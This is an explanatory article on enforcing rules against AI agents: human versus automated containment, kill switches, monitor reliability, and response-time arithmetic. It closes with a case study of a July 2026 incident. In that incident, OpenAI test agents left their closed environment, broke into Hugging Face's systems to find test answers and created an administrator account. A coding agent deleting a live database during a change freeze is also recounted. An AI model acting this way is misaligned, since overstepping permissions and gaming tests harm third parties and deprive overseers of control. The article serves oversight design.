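# Automated or Human-Controlled Enforcement Against AI Systems: Speed, Oversight and Limits on the Enforcer

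## What enforcement against AI systems involves

Enforcement against AI systems means detecting that an AI system has broken a rule and responding with anything from a warning to deletion. The rule can come from a law, a contract or a company's own settings. Most of the systems at issue are agents, which don't only answer questions but also use software tools to take actions such as sending email, changing files and paying bills. The enforcer is the person, organisation or software that responds, and the target system is the AI system it acts against.

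Enforcement against AI systems was mostly a subject for speculation until companies gave agents real permissions, because few systems could do much damage by themselves. In July 2026, during internal security tests at OpenAI, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. About 700 agents took part, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*. Legislators and security firms now argue about who should be able to stop such systems and how much of that work to leave to other software.

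### One case, four stages

In an invented example, a furniture maker runs an AI purchasing agent that may pay invoices of up to £2,000 from suppliers on an approved list. At ten past two on a Saturday morning, when nobody is in the office, the agent starts making £1,900 payments every forty seconds to a supplier that is not on the list.

Enforcement starts with detection. Monitoring software compares each payment with the list and flags the third one. At that point, it has found only a mismatch. An outsider may have hijacked the agent, or the finance director may have signed up a new supplier on Friday afternoon and forgotten to update the list. If the director did approve the supplier, the flag is a false positive, meaning a flag or action against a system that broke no rule.

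Then a person or an automated system has to decide what to do. The options range from waiting, to blocking payments to that one supplier, to stopping the agent altogether, which would also delay the timber order for Monday.

The decision can be hard to carry out. An agent consists of an AI model and a harness, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. Homeland Security News Wire points out that an instruction to stop does little if the agent can keep using its tools, so the furniture maker does better to freeze the payment account than to send the agent a message. Freezing the account does not recover money that has already left it. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*, an opinion piece on a very similar case, notes that stopping an agent may not cancel an instruction it has already sent to another system. Somebody has to check whether each payment is pending, complete or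 still possible to stop.

That checking belongs to review, the stage when a person finds out what happened and confirms, reverses or replaces the action. Review can take far longer than the other stages put together. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves the US intelligence agencies, warns that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks, and advises organisations to write a short-term containment plan before they deploy a system. Containment here means a temporary action that stops further harm and leaves the final decision open, whereas a sanction is meant to last. The Saturday freeze is containment. Permanently barring the agent from handling money would be a sanction, and that decision can wait for the evidence.

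### The ladder of actions

Five parties might act against the purchasing agent: the deploying firm (the furniture maker), the developer that trained the underlying model, the cloud provider that rents out the computers the agent runs on, the platform where the agent acts (here, the bank), and the state, including its regulators, prosecutors and courts. The table lists actions from mildest to harshest.

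| Action | In the purchasing case | Who can take it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warn | The agent or its operator gets a notice about the payment | Any of the five |
| Redirect | Software blocks the payment and offers an approved supplier instead | Deploying firm, developer |
| Rate-limit | The agent can make one payment an hour | Deploying firm, platform, cloud provider |
| Pause | The agent halts with its work and records intact | Deploying firm, cloud provider, developer if it hosts the agent |
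| Revoke credentials | The agent's bank login stops working | Deploying firm, platform |
| Shut down | The agent's software stops and cannot restart | Deploying firm, cloud provider, developer if it hosts the model; the state by order |
| Delete | The firm erases the agent, or the developer erases the model | Deploying firm, developer; the state by order |
| Penalise the owner | The furniture maker pays a fine or loses its account | The state; the platform, under its contract |

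Warnings come first because they are the least burdensome measure, but they work only if someone is there to heed them. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes a protocol for knowledge bases that many agents write together, with penalties that escalate from warnings to rate limits, suspension and finally bans. The paper notes that some agents are stateless, meaning they carry no memory from one session to the next. A warning to such an agent deters nothing unless a human operator reads it, and a rate limit only slows the harm the agent does.

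Software can run a ladder of sanctions like this by itself. *Institutional AI* (2026) simulated a market in which AI-run firms could collude, and a rule-following program punished collusion with a public warning, then rising fines, then suspension for a fixed number of rounds. The program checked each sanction against declared rules before applying it, and logged both the sanctions it applied and those it blocked. Firms could also earn credits that reduced their fines. Mistakes do less harm in a simulated market, where a wrongful suspension puts nobody out of work.

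Redirecting an agent is a newer idea. In ETN's *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino* (the Finnish title calls the kill switch a last resort), the security company Check Point separates hijacked agents from over-eager ones, which try to use forbidden tools because they pursue their tasks too hard. It wants software to stop a hijacked agent at once. Check Point says over-eager agents are much more common, and for these it prefers to block the single step and offer a safe alternative. In the company's own experiments, this prevented attacks about as well as plain blocking did, and agents finished their tasks nearly as often as with no safeguard. These are a vendor's results from a research setting, but it is reasonable to expect staff to work around a safeguard that keeps interrupting useful work.

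For enforcement actions of intermediate severity, the main risk is confusing actions that look alike. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an agent's credentials four possible states (registered, active, suspended and retired) to keep revocation distinct from deletion. A suspended agent can return to work, while a retired agent cannot, but its records survive and reviewers will need them. Deletion may destroy the evidence of what went wrong, so it is a poor choice outside working hours, before anyone has reviewed the incident.

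The bank can cut the agent off without asking the furniture maker. *Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic analysis of when platforms may refuse other people's agents, would let a platform suspend or end access for documented breaches, subject to procedural safeguards. It would also allow a temporary suspension before full review when the risk is immediate and severe. The safeguards are meant to stop platforms from using safety as a pretext for shutting out agents they would rather not serve.

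Shutdown gets most of the public attention. In November 2026 the security company CrowdStrike began selling a tool that, by its own account, terminates an agent, blocks its relaunch and cuts its network access. In Cybernews's *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of the rival firm Mitiga compared such a tool to a brake, because it gives no guidance on when to use it. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* asks whether the vendor or the customer controls the switch when AI sits inside business software, and notes that a shutdown could disrupt critical services. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US Congress introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to halt them. British guidance focuses on the firm deploying the system instead. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC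 Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to decide before deployment who owns an agent, who monitors it and who can stop it. According to CIR Magazine's *NCSC* coverage, it also wants them to keep an emergency shutdown ready. The two approaches are compatible because they stop different things, since a firm that halts its own agent does not stop other copies of the same model.

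Enforcers must identify an agent's owner before they can penalise them. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current technical protocols can show that someone authorised an agent, but not who is legally responsible for it. When the owner is obvious, blaming the agent is unlikely to work. In a 2024 Canadian case they cite, the tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

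On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, asking a court to order changes in the company's practices and to make it give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state also wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. No court had ruled on the claims when those reports were published.

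### Degrees of human control

Any of these actions can involve people to varying degrees. With a human in the loop, nothing happens until a person approves it, so the furniture maker's duty manager has to agree before the software freezes the account. With a human on the loop, the software acts unless a person stops it. It might announce that it will freeze the account in two minutes, giving the manager that long to object. Under after-the-fact review, the software freezes the account at once and the manager later confirms or lifts the freeze. Finally, there may be no human control at all.

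Not every official list uses these categories. *Key terms*, a glossary from the Australian government, has entries for humans in, on and out of the loop but none for review afterwards. The software company Red Hat treats such review as a separate category, "human behind the loop". The distinction is useful because a person on the loop can prevent a mistake, while a person who reviews afterwards can only reverse it, if the action is reversible. In an example of a reversible action from the Spanish government's open-data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), a bank's software blocks a suspicious payment, and an analyst can review the block and lift it.

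The degree of automation can differ between the functions of a single system. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) identifies four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and rates the automation of each on a scale from 1, where the person does everything, to 10, where the machine does everything and ignores the person. *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022) applies the model to software that watches executive coaching sessions for unusual behaviour. The software scores 10 on acquiring and analysing information and 1 on choosing and carrying out an action, because the coach alone works out what a cue means and what to do about it.

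Detection in the purchasing case covers the two information functions, and enforcement also needs review because the enforcer may have targeted the wrong system. Four degrees of control at each of four stages give 256 possible arrangements, many of them impractical. In one sensible arrangement, software detects the odd payments and freezes the account automatically, and the manager reviews the freeze in the morning. In another, the same software detects the payments, but the manager must approve the freeze. Both could be described as automated enforcement with human oversight, but they carry different risks. If the manager takes twenty minutes to answer the phone, the second arrangement lets through another thirty payments, worth £57,000. The first stops the agent's work overnight unnecessarily if the supplier turns out to be genuine.

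*Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) concludes from earlier studies that automating information gathering, analysis and the final action brings more benefits and fewer problems than automating the decision. It adds that people find a machine's errors harder to spot as tasks grow more complex. These findings favour keeping a person at the decision stage, but they come from work on automation in general and do not settle what to do when a decision is needed outside working hours.

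Adding a human reviewer does not finish the design either. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out that human approval is only something a rule can call for. Someone still has to write the rule that says when to ask, what to show the reviewer and what approval permits. Reviewers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing agents itself wears down the skills that oversight needs.

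### Where the idea came from

The idea of using one AI system to police others predates the agents that now make it practical, and early versions were much more ambitious. In 2011 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed a machine somewhat more intelligent than people, connected to worldwide surveillance and in control of a large force of robots. It would hold back dangerous technologies, including rival AI, while humanity worked out how to build something better, and it would hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. It would have strong inhibitions against changing its own goals, rapidly changing its own intelligence, and doing anything a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of it in advance. But the machine itself would estimate what the majority would oppose. It would detect, decide and act alone, and people could only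 offer suggestions, which its goals would require it to consider with an open mind. Goertzel admitted that he had no perfect answer to the worry that people might specify the goals badly and then be unable to correct them.

*Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, a 2016 essay by Amitai and Oren Etzioni, made a much more modest proposal for "AI Guardians", programs that check whether AI systems in use, such as self-driving cars, have strayed from the law or from their programmers' guidelines. Some guardians would only investigate, audit or monitor, but one type, the enforcer, could act. If hackers repeatedly got into a military contractor's computers, the enforcer would alert the contractor and, if the contractor ignored the alerts, tell its clients or suspend its clearance. The target in this example is a careless company, but the steps are the same. The enforcer could detect,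 warn and suspend on its own, and the essay includes no step at which anyone hears the contractor's side. As a last resort, humans could turn the system off, since the Etzionis wanted every system, including the guardians, to have an off switch and none to be completely autonomous. They also noted that a guardian need not be cleverer than its target, and compared it to a household circuit breaker, a simple device that protects a complicated system. Engineers also use the term "circuit breaker" for a rule that automatically slows or halts activity when a measurement passes a threshold.

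In *Narrow AI Nanny*, written around 2018, Alexey Turchin kept Goertzel's global scale but dropped the superhuman machine, since controlling one would raise the same problem it was meant to solve. His "AI police" would use narrow AI, software that is good at particular tasks, to watch every research centre capable of building a dangerous system and identify anyone doing banned work. The AI would mostly detect and predict. The state running it would decide what to do next, and that state would probably be a nuclear superpower that had used AI to dominate the others. Turchin calls this plan "not what we recommend" and lists world war, totalitarian government and corruption among its dangers. He also worries that the system would have a blind spot at its centre, where the police themselves are. Human control does not remove that worry, because it then matters who those people are and who can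 overrule them.

The furniture maker faces the same problem on a smaller scale. The harm grows by £171,000 for every hour it delays. Acting faster leads to more mistakes and means letting software stop other people's work without anyone checking the decision first.

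## The argument that speed forces full automation

At the purchasing agent's rate of payment, each minute of waiting costs the furniture maker £2,850. The obvious remedy is to stop waiting, which means taking out the person who has to approve the freeze. Security executives, engineers and legal scholars have made versions of this argument about AI systems generally. In full, it has six steps:

1. Target systems act within seconds, and many of them can act at once.
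2. The harm grows with each action they take.
3. People need minutes or hours to understand a problem and approve a response.
4. An enforcer that waits for a person therefore loses to the target system.
5. Organisations that remove the wait do better than those that keep it.
6. So organisations remove people from enforcement step by step, even where nobody chose that outcome.

The first four steps describe a race between an enforcer and its target, and the last two describe one between rival organisations or states. The two races need different evidence because either can happen without the other. A company with no competitors could still lose money to a fast agent, and a company might cut its reviewers because a competitor had done so, even if its own agents never misbehaved.

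### Who makes the argument

At a panel at the March 2026 RSAC conference, a large annual meeting of the security industry, Francis deSouza, who runs Google Cloud's security products business, said that human-led defence was "long gone" because a person in the loop is too slow against an attacking agent. According to IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026), Vodafone's head of security, Emma Smith, added that companies already trust technical controls more than ones that depend on human behaviour. PayPal's head of security, Shaun Khalfan, said his company had given up human-led defence in "some high-confidence use cases". Expert Insights' *Humans Can’t Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn’t Try* reports that deSouza told the panel the response must be "AI fighting AI".

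DeSouza sells the kind of defence he recommends. Smith and Khalfan have to protect their own companies, so their agreement is better evidence, although IT Brew reports no results from either. Sellers and buyers at the conference each disagreed among themselves, however. Erez Yalon of Checkmarx, which also sells security products, said most organisations were far from ready to let AI control their security. David Boda of Nationwide, a British building society, would not let an agent lead his defence today, but he wants to be able to if organised criminals start using agents. The research firm Forrester complains in *RSAC 2026* (2026), its sceptical account of the event, that vendors had merely added agentic AI to advice they could have given in 2006.

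In Communications of the ACM's *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves*, the engineer Rahul Chandel argues that companies should write the rules into the system itself, so that it can quarantine a suspicious transaction or suspend trading without human approval. He was frustrated that his team's platform sent two million messages a second across 47 markets while every new algorithm waited weeks for legal and compliance review. Chandel claims that self-governing systems have handled billions in value more reliably than manual review, but he gives no error rates. A reader objected that this puts governance inside the system being governed, and that legal and ethical standards need interpretation. Chandel replied that people would write the rules and machines would only execute them. He added that he had routine work such as fraud detection in mind, and that in any high-stakes case the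 system should halt and call a person.

Legal scholars have mostly written about monitoring AI agents. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, draws on the law and economics of agency, which study one party acting on another's behalf and usually rely on monitoring as a protection. He argues that monitoring AI agents will be expensive if they work at superhuman speed and scale, and that some of their work, such as running an online shop, is hard to judge even with plenty of time. He also cites the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who see something circular in asking people to supervise machines designed to outperform them. Kolt calls using other AI agents as monitors "promising—though potentially perilous", because they can fail in the same ways as the agents they watch. He also points out that monitoring identifies problems but does not penalise or prevent them. His argument therefore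 supports automating detection, but leaves open who should decide how to respond.

The six-step argument concludes that enforcement must be fully automated, but most of its best-known supporters stop short of that. In an interview with SiliconANGLE (2026), deSouza kept people in charge of guardrails, policies and strategy. Emre Kazim, whose company Holistic AI sells AI governance software, writes in *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall. It’s time for AI to oversee AI* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) that people should set the thresholds and that every automatic action should be reversible.

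### The race between enforcer and target

The evidence that attackers have become faster is good, but the published figures measure different things. SiliconANGLE cites a report from Google's Mandiant which found that the median time between an attacker's first access to a network and the hand-over to a second group of attackers fell from eight hours to 22 seconds. The second group may take much longer to do any damage, though. DeSouza's figure at RSAC measures a step closer to the damage, the time attackers need to move from the first compromised machine to others. He said it had dropped from more than ten minutes to under thirty seconds. That is too little time to reliably wake a manager, explain the problem and get an answer.

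The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, an opinion piece on defence, relies on a tracker called the Zero Day Clock, which measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that uses it. That average fell below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026, and the tracker projects one minute by 2028. These numbers are alarming for anyone who has to repair software, but they are weaker evidence against human approval, since an approval that takes twenty minutes uses only a small part of a day.

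The claim that harm grows with each action fits the purchasing agent and would fit a group of hundreds like the one in the Hugging Face break-in, but it does not fit every case. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a 2025 trial in which a coding agent deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes. One action did all the harm, so an automatic enforcer that reacted to the deletion would have been as useless as a human one. A stored snapshot saved the data.

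Human slowness also doesn't mean the enforcer must lose, because waiting is a disadvantage only if the target can keep acting in the meantime. Suppose the bank holds any payment to an unlisted supplier until the duty manager approves it. If the manager takes twenty minutes to answer the phone, the payment goes out twenty minutes late or not at all, and the agent gains nothing by submitting another every forty seconds. In the case deSouza has in mind, the agent belongs to an attacker. A company can't build an approval step into that agent, but it can put one in front of whatever the attacker wants to reach.

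### The race between rivals

Military writers have explained the competitive pressure most fully. The Cipher Brief describes combat decisions as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. AI can make the first two stages almost instant, but the whole cycle still moves at human pace if a person has to decide. If an adversary removes people from its own cycle, human review becomes "both a safeguard and a structural disadvantage". The article applies this argument only to a particular class of decisions and begins with cyber operations, because autonomous killing raises questions that the author thinks nobody is ready to answer.

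Two rivals may both prefer to keep people in charge of the decision, yet each may automate for fear that the other will do it first. As a way out, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that each country might do best by insisting that its adversaries keep human control of their weapons. States can show some restraint in practice. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that several have given assurances about keeping people in nuclear launch decisions, though it is less confident about all the nuclear powers.

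The pressure on companies is milder but more constant. Jason Bloomberg, whose firm Intellyx advises technology vendors, argues in SiliconANGLE's *Why ‘human in the loop’ falls short* (2026) that businesses want their agents faster, more powerful and less dependent on staff. He expects them to keep pushing to automate even the tasks that people should retain. Ghanem gives two separate causes for the drift toward automation. Reviewers stop checking a system that is usually right, and managers come to see the approval step as a bottleneck. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also reports that users of current agents grow weary of repeated approval requests and stop paying attention to what they approve.

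A company can also remove people deliberately, through steps that each seem sensible. Randall Degges of the software company Snyk described one method to IT Brew, in which a company logs the machine's decisions, has a person judge whether they would have made the same ones, and drops the person as agreement approaches 100%. But high agreement doesn't establish that the decisions are accurate. Ghanem points out that someone who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view no longer judges independently, so agreement can rise without the decisions improving. Agreement on routine cases is also weak evidence of how the machine will handle an unusual one, which may be where a person is needed.

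The best figures on how well automated systems perform without waiting for people come from the final of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The rules banned human help. Ghanem reports that the systems found 54 of 63 planted software flaws and produced accepted patches for 68% of those they found. They also discovered eighteen previously unknown flaws in real software. This is strong evidence that machines can do useful security work alone, but weaker evidence about enforcement, because no contestant had to explain to a customer why it had shut down a legitimate system.

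The structure of the incentives carries over from the military literature, and so does a warning about who describes them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) responds to the rivalry argument by suggesting that companies selling military AI may have exaggerated the threats, and that the "race" may be more rhetoric than reality. The same suspicion is fair in commercial security, where a vendor gains if each customer believes its rivals have already automated.

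Competing companies, unlike rival militaries, usually answer to a common government, and a rule that binds them all removes the advantage of cutting reviewers. The European Union's AI Act moves toward such a rule by requiring providers of high-risk AI systems to design them for human oversight. But *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the companies using those systems have no clear duty to put the oversight measures into practice, so much of the pressure to cut reviewers remains.

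### Containment needs speed, punishment does not

The need for speed is a reason to automate the furniture maker's freeze, but the urgency ends once money stops leaving. If the company takes longer to decide on a permanent ban, it loses only the agent's work in the meantime.

Ghanem turns this into a design in which an accountable person decides in advance which actions a machine may take at speed, and within what limits. Every action in this "envelope" must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. Slowing a burst of login attempts or isolating a computer that is sending out stolen data could qualify. The machine must wait for approval before taking any other action, however urgent. The design addresses the complaint that people are slow by having them decide before the incident. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that control does not require a person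 to approve every action. It also warns that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to run essential services afterwards. A temporary pause can cause the same problem.

Advocates of automation can reply that there are too many cases for human reviewers to handle promptly. If software pauses thousands of agents a day, reviewers may take weeks to reach some of them, and a pause that lasts for weeks looks a lot like a punishment. The backlog is a real problem, but it harms the owners of the paused agents, who would benefit from a faster review or a pause that expires. Letting software make the pause permanent would help neither them nor the victims.

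### Slow detection

Kazim supports his case with market crashes, runaway advertising spending and mass account lockouts, where he says the failure spreads before anyone realises something is wrong. Removing the human approver would not have helped, because nobody had yet noticed the problem or asked for approval.

For harm that accumulates at a steady rate, the loss before a stop is roughly

loss = rate of harm × (time to notice + time to decide + time to carry out the decision).

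Suppose the furniture maker had no monitoring software, and a bookkeeper found the payments three hours after they started. By then £513,000 would have gone, if the account held that much. If it took another twenty minutes to reach the manager, the company would lose a further £57,000. Automating the approval would prevent that last tenth of the loss, while the alert on the third payment would have prevented nearly all of it.

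Computer Weekly's *Assume autonomy* advocates defence at machine speed, but concedes that autonomy amplifies the problem of poor visibility and that an organisation that cannot see its own systems would be automating "guesswork".

Kazim proposes automating detection too, with an independent AI that watches continuously and refers serious risks to people. That seems right, and people who want to keep human approval have no reason to oppose it. Making sure the monitor detects the right things is harder. Ghanem shows why it may not if it is built from the same kind of model as its target. He writes about software flaws, but the same arithmetic applies to broken rules. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 200 of 10,000 tasks, and its monitor misses 10% of violations that testers plant independently. If the two systems fail independently, 20 of the agent's violations get through. If they tend to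 fail in the same situations, the monitor might miss half of the agent's violations, and 100 get through. Ghanem divides the miss rate for the agent's own violations by the miss rate for planted ones and calls the result the coincident-failure ratio. It is 5 here and would be 1 for independent systems. He cites an experiment in which a majority vote among five different models achieved less than half of the reliability gain that independence would have given, and notes that the experiment has not yet been peer reviewed.

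Designers of a fast enforcer must also decide in advance what should trigger it. Gardhouse and colleagues raise this as a problem for kill switches, since designers cannot foresee every situation an agent will meet. Removing the human approver makes the problem worse, because a person will sometimes recognise a case that the designers did not foresee.

### Slowing the target instead

If the difficulty is a mismatch of speeds, an organisation can reduce it by slowing the agent. Jason Bloomberg's list of options includes narrow permissions, rate limits, mandatory delays and approval by several people. With a limit of one payment an hour, the agent could make at most one more payment, worth £1,900, during the furniture maker's twenty-minute wait. Without the limit, it would make thirty.

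Bloomberg himself doubts that such limits will last. He predicts in SiliconANGLE that "the business will win" when it wants more powerful agents and the governance team wants to limit their power. He lists delays as a separate source of conflict, because businesses also want their automations to run faster. Gardhouse and colleagues add that overseeing an agent can be so burdensome that it defeats the purpose of using one, which is to have it work alone.

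Both objections depend on how fast the legitimate work has to be. A furniture maker that pays a handful of invoices a day loses very little under an hourly limit. A fraud-detection system that checks millions of transactions an hour could not do its job under a similar limit, and no company can impose a limit on a criminal's agent. Slowing the target therefore works well for many of the agents that organisations run themselves, but does almost nothing against the attacks the RSAC speakers described.

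Bloomberg would go further and never let agents make decisions that directly affect the business. The purchasing agent would then prepare payments for staff to send. This would remove the speed problem but also make the agent much less useful.

### When two automatic systems meet

Fast enforcement can also set off a fast response. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which countries program their red lines into military drones. One border violation triggers an automatic counterattack, which crosses another red line, and the exchange escalates into a world war. This scenario is speculative, but less extreme versions have happened. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) recounts how automated trading systems took about a trillion dollars off the value of the US stock market within minutes during the 2010 "flash crash".

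A designer also cannot assume that the software will avoid escalation. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes a military simulation in which all five language models tested escalated in some form, even when peaceful alternatives were available. People have sometimes shown more restraint. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 disregarded a computer warning of an American attack.

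In business, the equivalent might begin with a mistaken freeze on a furniture maker's payments to a timber supplier. The supplier's software treats the missed payment as a default and stops deliveries. The furniture maker's software then treats the stopped deliveries as a sign of fraud and blocks every account linked to the supplier. By morning, two honest companies have stopped doing business with each other, although both systems followed their rules.

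Chandel and Kazim would both build in automatic halts for such cases, which should help. But one company's halt does not stop the other company's software, and neither designer can test against rules they have never seen. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) is more hopeful. It accepts that automated escalation could outpace diplomacy, but notes that Cold War leaders de-escalated under great pressure and that AI might improve early warning. However, those leaders had time to talk, and automatic retaliation takes that time away.

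The danger is much smaller when the enforcer acts only on its own systems. Pausing its own agent gives other companies' software nothing to retaliate against, unless the pause interrupts a service that another company needs. The military comparison becomes relevant when the enforcer blocks a partner or strikes back at an attacker's computers.

### What the argument establishes

Even if all these replies are right, there is still a good case for automatic containment when harm mounts faster than a person can respond and nobody can easily slow the target or hold its actions beforehand. The software must also detect violations well enough to be trusted, and the action must be reversible and mostly confined to the enforcer's own systems. If the furniture maker has no rate limit, its Saturday-night freeze meets these conditions. A person can then review the freeze while the money stays where it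 is.

Automatic sanctions would need a separate justification, and deterrence does not obviously provide one. Kolt argues that fines and loss of liberty may not deter AI agents, which do not by default value money or freedom. Training them to value freedom might backfire by giving them a reason to resist being shut down. The penalty has to deter the people who own or build the agent, and they respond at human speed. A fine that reached the furniture maker's directors within forty seconds would probably change their behaviour no more than one that arrived after an investigation, which might show that the supplier was genuine.

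## Working out how much time there is to act

To find out whether it can wait for its duty manager, the furniture maker has to compare its three delays (noticing, deciding and acting) with the time it has. Enforcement succeeds only if

detection time + decision time + time to take effect < time until serious harm.

### Measuring each delay

Detection time runs from the first action that breaks a rule until an alert reaches a person or program that can act on it. Staff can measure it after an incident by comparing the agent's log with the time the alert arrived. Past incidents make detection look faster than it is, because the records leave out every violation that nobody noticed. Planting test violations gives a more accurate figure.

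Decision time runs from the alert to the order to stop, so clicking "acknowledge" does not end it. It includes finding the right person, explaining what the agent has done and weighing the chance of a false positive. People often lack the facts they need to decide. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* reports a survey of IT leaders by WanAware, which sells monitoring software. Nine in ten thought they could root out rogue agents, but only 26% thought they could measure the agents' impact within minutes.

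The time to take effect is the time between the order and the agent's last completed action. Staff should measure it at the accounts and tools the agent uses, because a control panel can show "stopped" while earlier instructions are still going through.

The time until serious harm is measured from the same first action as detection time. It ends when the damage exceeds what the organisation can accept, often because nobody can reverse it any more. Somebody has to choose that limit. An agent's permissions are a better guide to how soon it could be reached than the agent's past behaviour, since an agent that has always paid three invoices a day may still be able to pay ninety an hour. There is often plenty of time to act. Jared Phipps, whose company JetStream Security sells software for controlling agents, told IT Brew that a rogue agent is usually stuck in a loop that wastes computing. That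 costs money, but few companies would need to stop it within seconds.

Planning with typical values is risky. If the duty manager usually answers in five minutes but takes an hour one night in ten, a plan that allows ten minutes for the decision will fail on those nights.

### A worked example

In another invented case, a city library uses an AI agent to sort its digital photographs. One night it starts deleting pictures at a rate of one every two seconds when it should be moving them. The library's recycle bin holds 300 files, and once it is full, each deletion permanently erases the oldest file in it. The first permanent loss therefore comes ten minutes after the first deletion.

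Monitoring software takes two minutes to detect the deletions, the duty librarian takes fifteen minutes to approve a hold, and the hold takes 35 seconds to take effect. If the software can place the hold by itself, the response takes 155 seconds and the agent deletes about 78 pictures, all of which the library can recover. If the librarian has to approve the hold, the response takes 1,055 seconds and the agent deletes about 528 pictures, of which the library cannot recover 228.

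Now suppose that the software checks the archive only occasionally, so that detection takes six hours.

| Pictures deleted before the agent stops | Detection takes 2 minutes | Detection takes 6 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic hold | 78 | 10,818 |
| Hold after human approval | 528 | 11,268 |

Taking the librarian out of the process prevents 450 deletions whether detection is fast or slow. With fast detection, that is 85% of the deletions, and the library loses no pictures instead of some. With slow detection, it is only 4%, and the library loses more than 10,000 pictures whether or not the librarian places the hold.

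The library can extend the deadline as well as respond faster. A recycle bin with room for 600 files would give the library twenty minutes, enough for the librarian to answer. Limiting the agent to one deletion every four seconds would also allow enough time, because the agent would delete only 264 pictures before the approved hold took effect.

### The response to the Hugging Face break-in

Few real incidents are documented as well as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems without some of the safeguards used in its public products. The agents were supposed to stay in a closed test environment, but they broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test.

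The response times below come from OpenAI's and Hugging Face's own records. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives many of the times to the minute, and *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* includes extracts from Hugging Face's reconstruction. OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike validate key findings, and worked with METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study the risks of AI models, on a separate assessment of how the agents behaved.

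| Time (UTC) | Event | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity in a test. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop | Early warning |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have compromised an internal server and takes it offline. Tests resume on 7 July | Partial containment |
| 9 July, 02:28 | First agent action that Hugging Face later recovers from logs | First action |
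| 11 July, 04:38 | First confirmed leak of information from Hugging Face's live systems | Harm begins |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recovered action, after Hugging Face cuts network access | Containment by the victim |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by unidentified AI agents | Disclosure by the victim |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity on its own systems | Detection by OpenAI |
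| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's responders begin stopping the test runs | Containment by OpenAI |
| 20 July | The two companies match stolen credentials, and OpenAI blocks the test entirely | Attribution |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its agents were involved | Disclosure by OpenAI |

The alert that started OpenAI's response came eight days and seven hours after the first confirmed leak, and OpenAI began stopping the runs five and a half hours later. Detection therefore took up about 97% of the delay. A program that stopped the runs the instant the alert arrived on 19 July would not have helped Hugging Face, which had ended the intrusion six days earlier.

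It would have helped OpenAI, because the agents that set off the alert were extending their access to OpenAI's own systems during those five and a half hours. One of them created an administrator account at 16:48, and responders deleted the account at 00:55 the next morning.

However, OpenAI had received warnings, so calling the earlier delay a detection problem may be too generous. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* coverage dates the behaviour behind the break-in to more than two months before it happened. The alert on 27 June led responders to the right test, but people then decided to let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. If the delay is measured from 27 June, the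 detection software worked but the decision was wrong, and a faster approver would have made the same mistake sooner.

An automatic stop on 27 June would have ended that run and might have prompted a closer look at the others. But the test was meant to show whether models could attack computers, so activity that resembled an attack was presumably common, and a rule that halted every such run might have made the test impossible. The responders needed a way to distinguish an attack on the assigned target from an attack on anything else.

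Hugging Face had a similar problem. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* notes that several layers of security software produced signals, but nobody raised the severity of the alerts, so the signals were not connected during the attack. The busiest day was a Saturday, when the agents took 7,677 recorded actions, or about one every eleven seconds. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI software that sorts security alerts with eventually flagging the intrusion. The company has since changed its system so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

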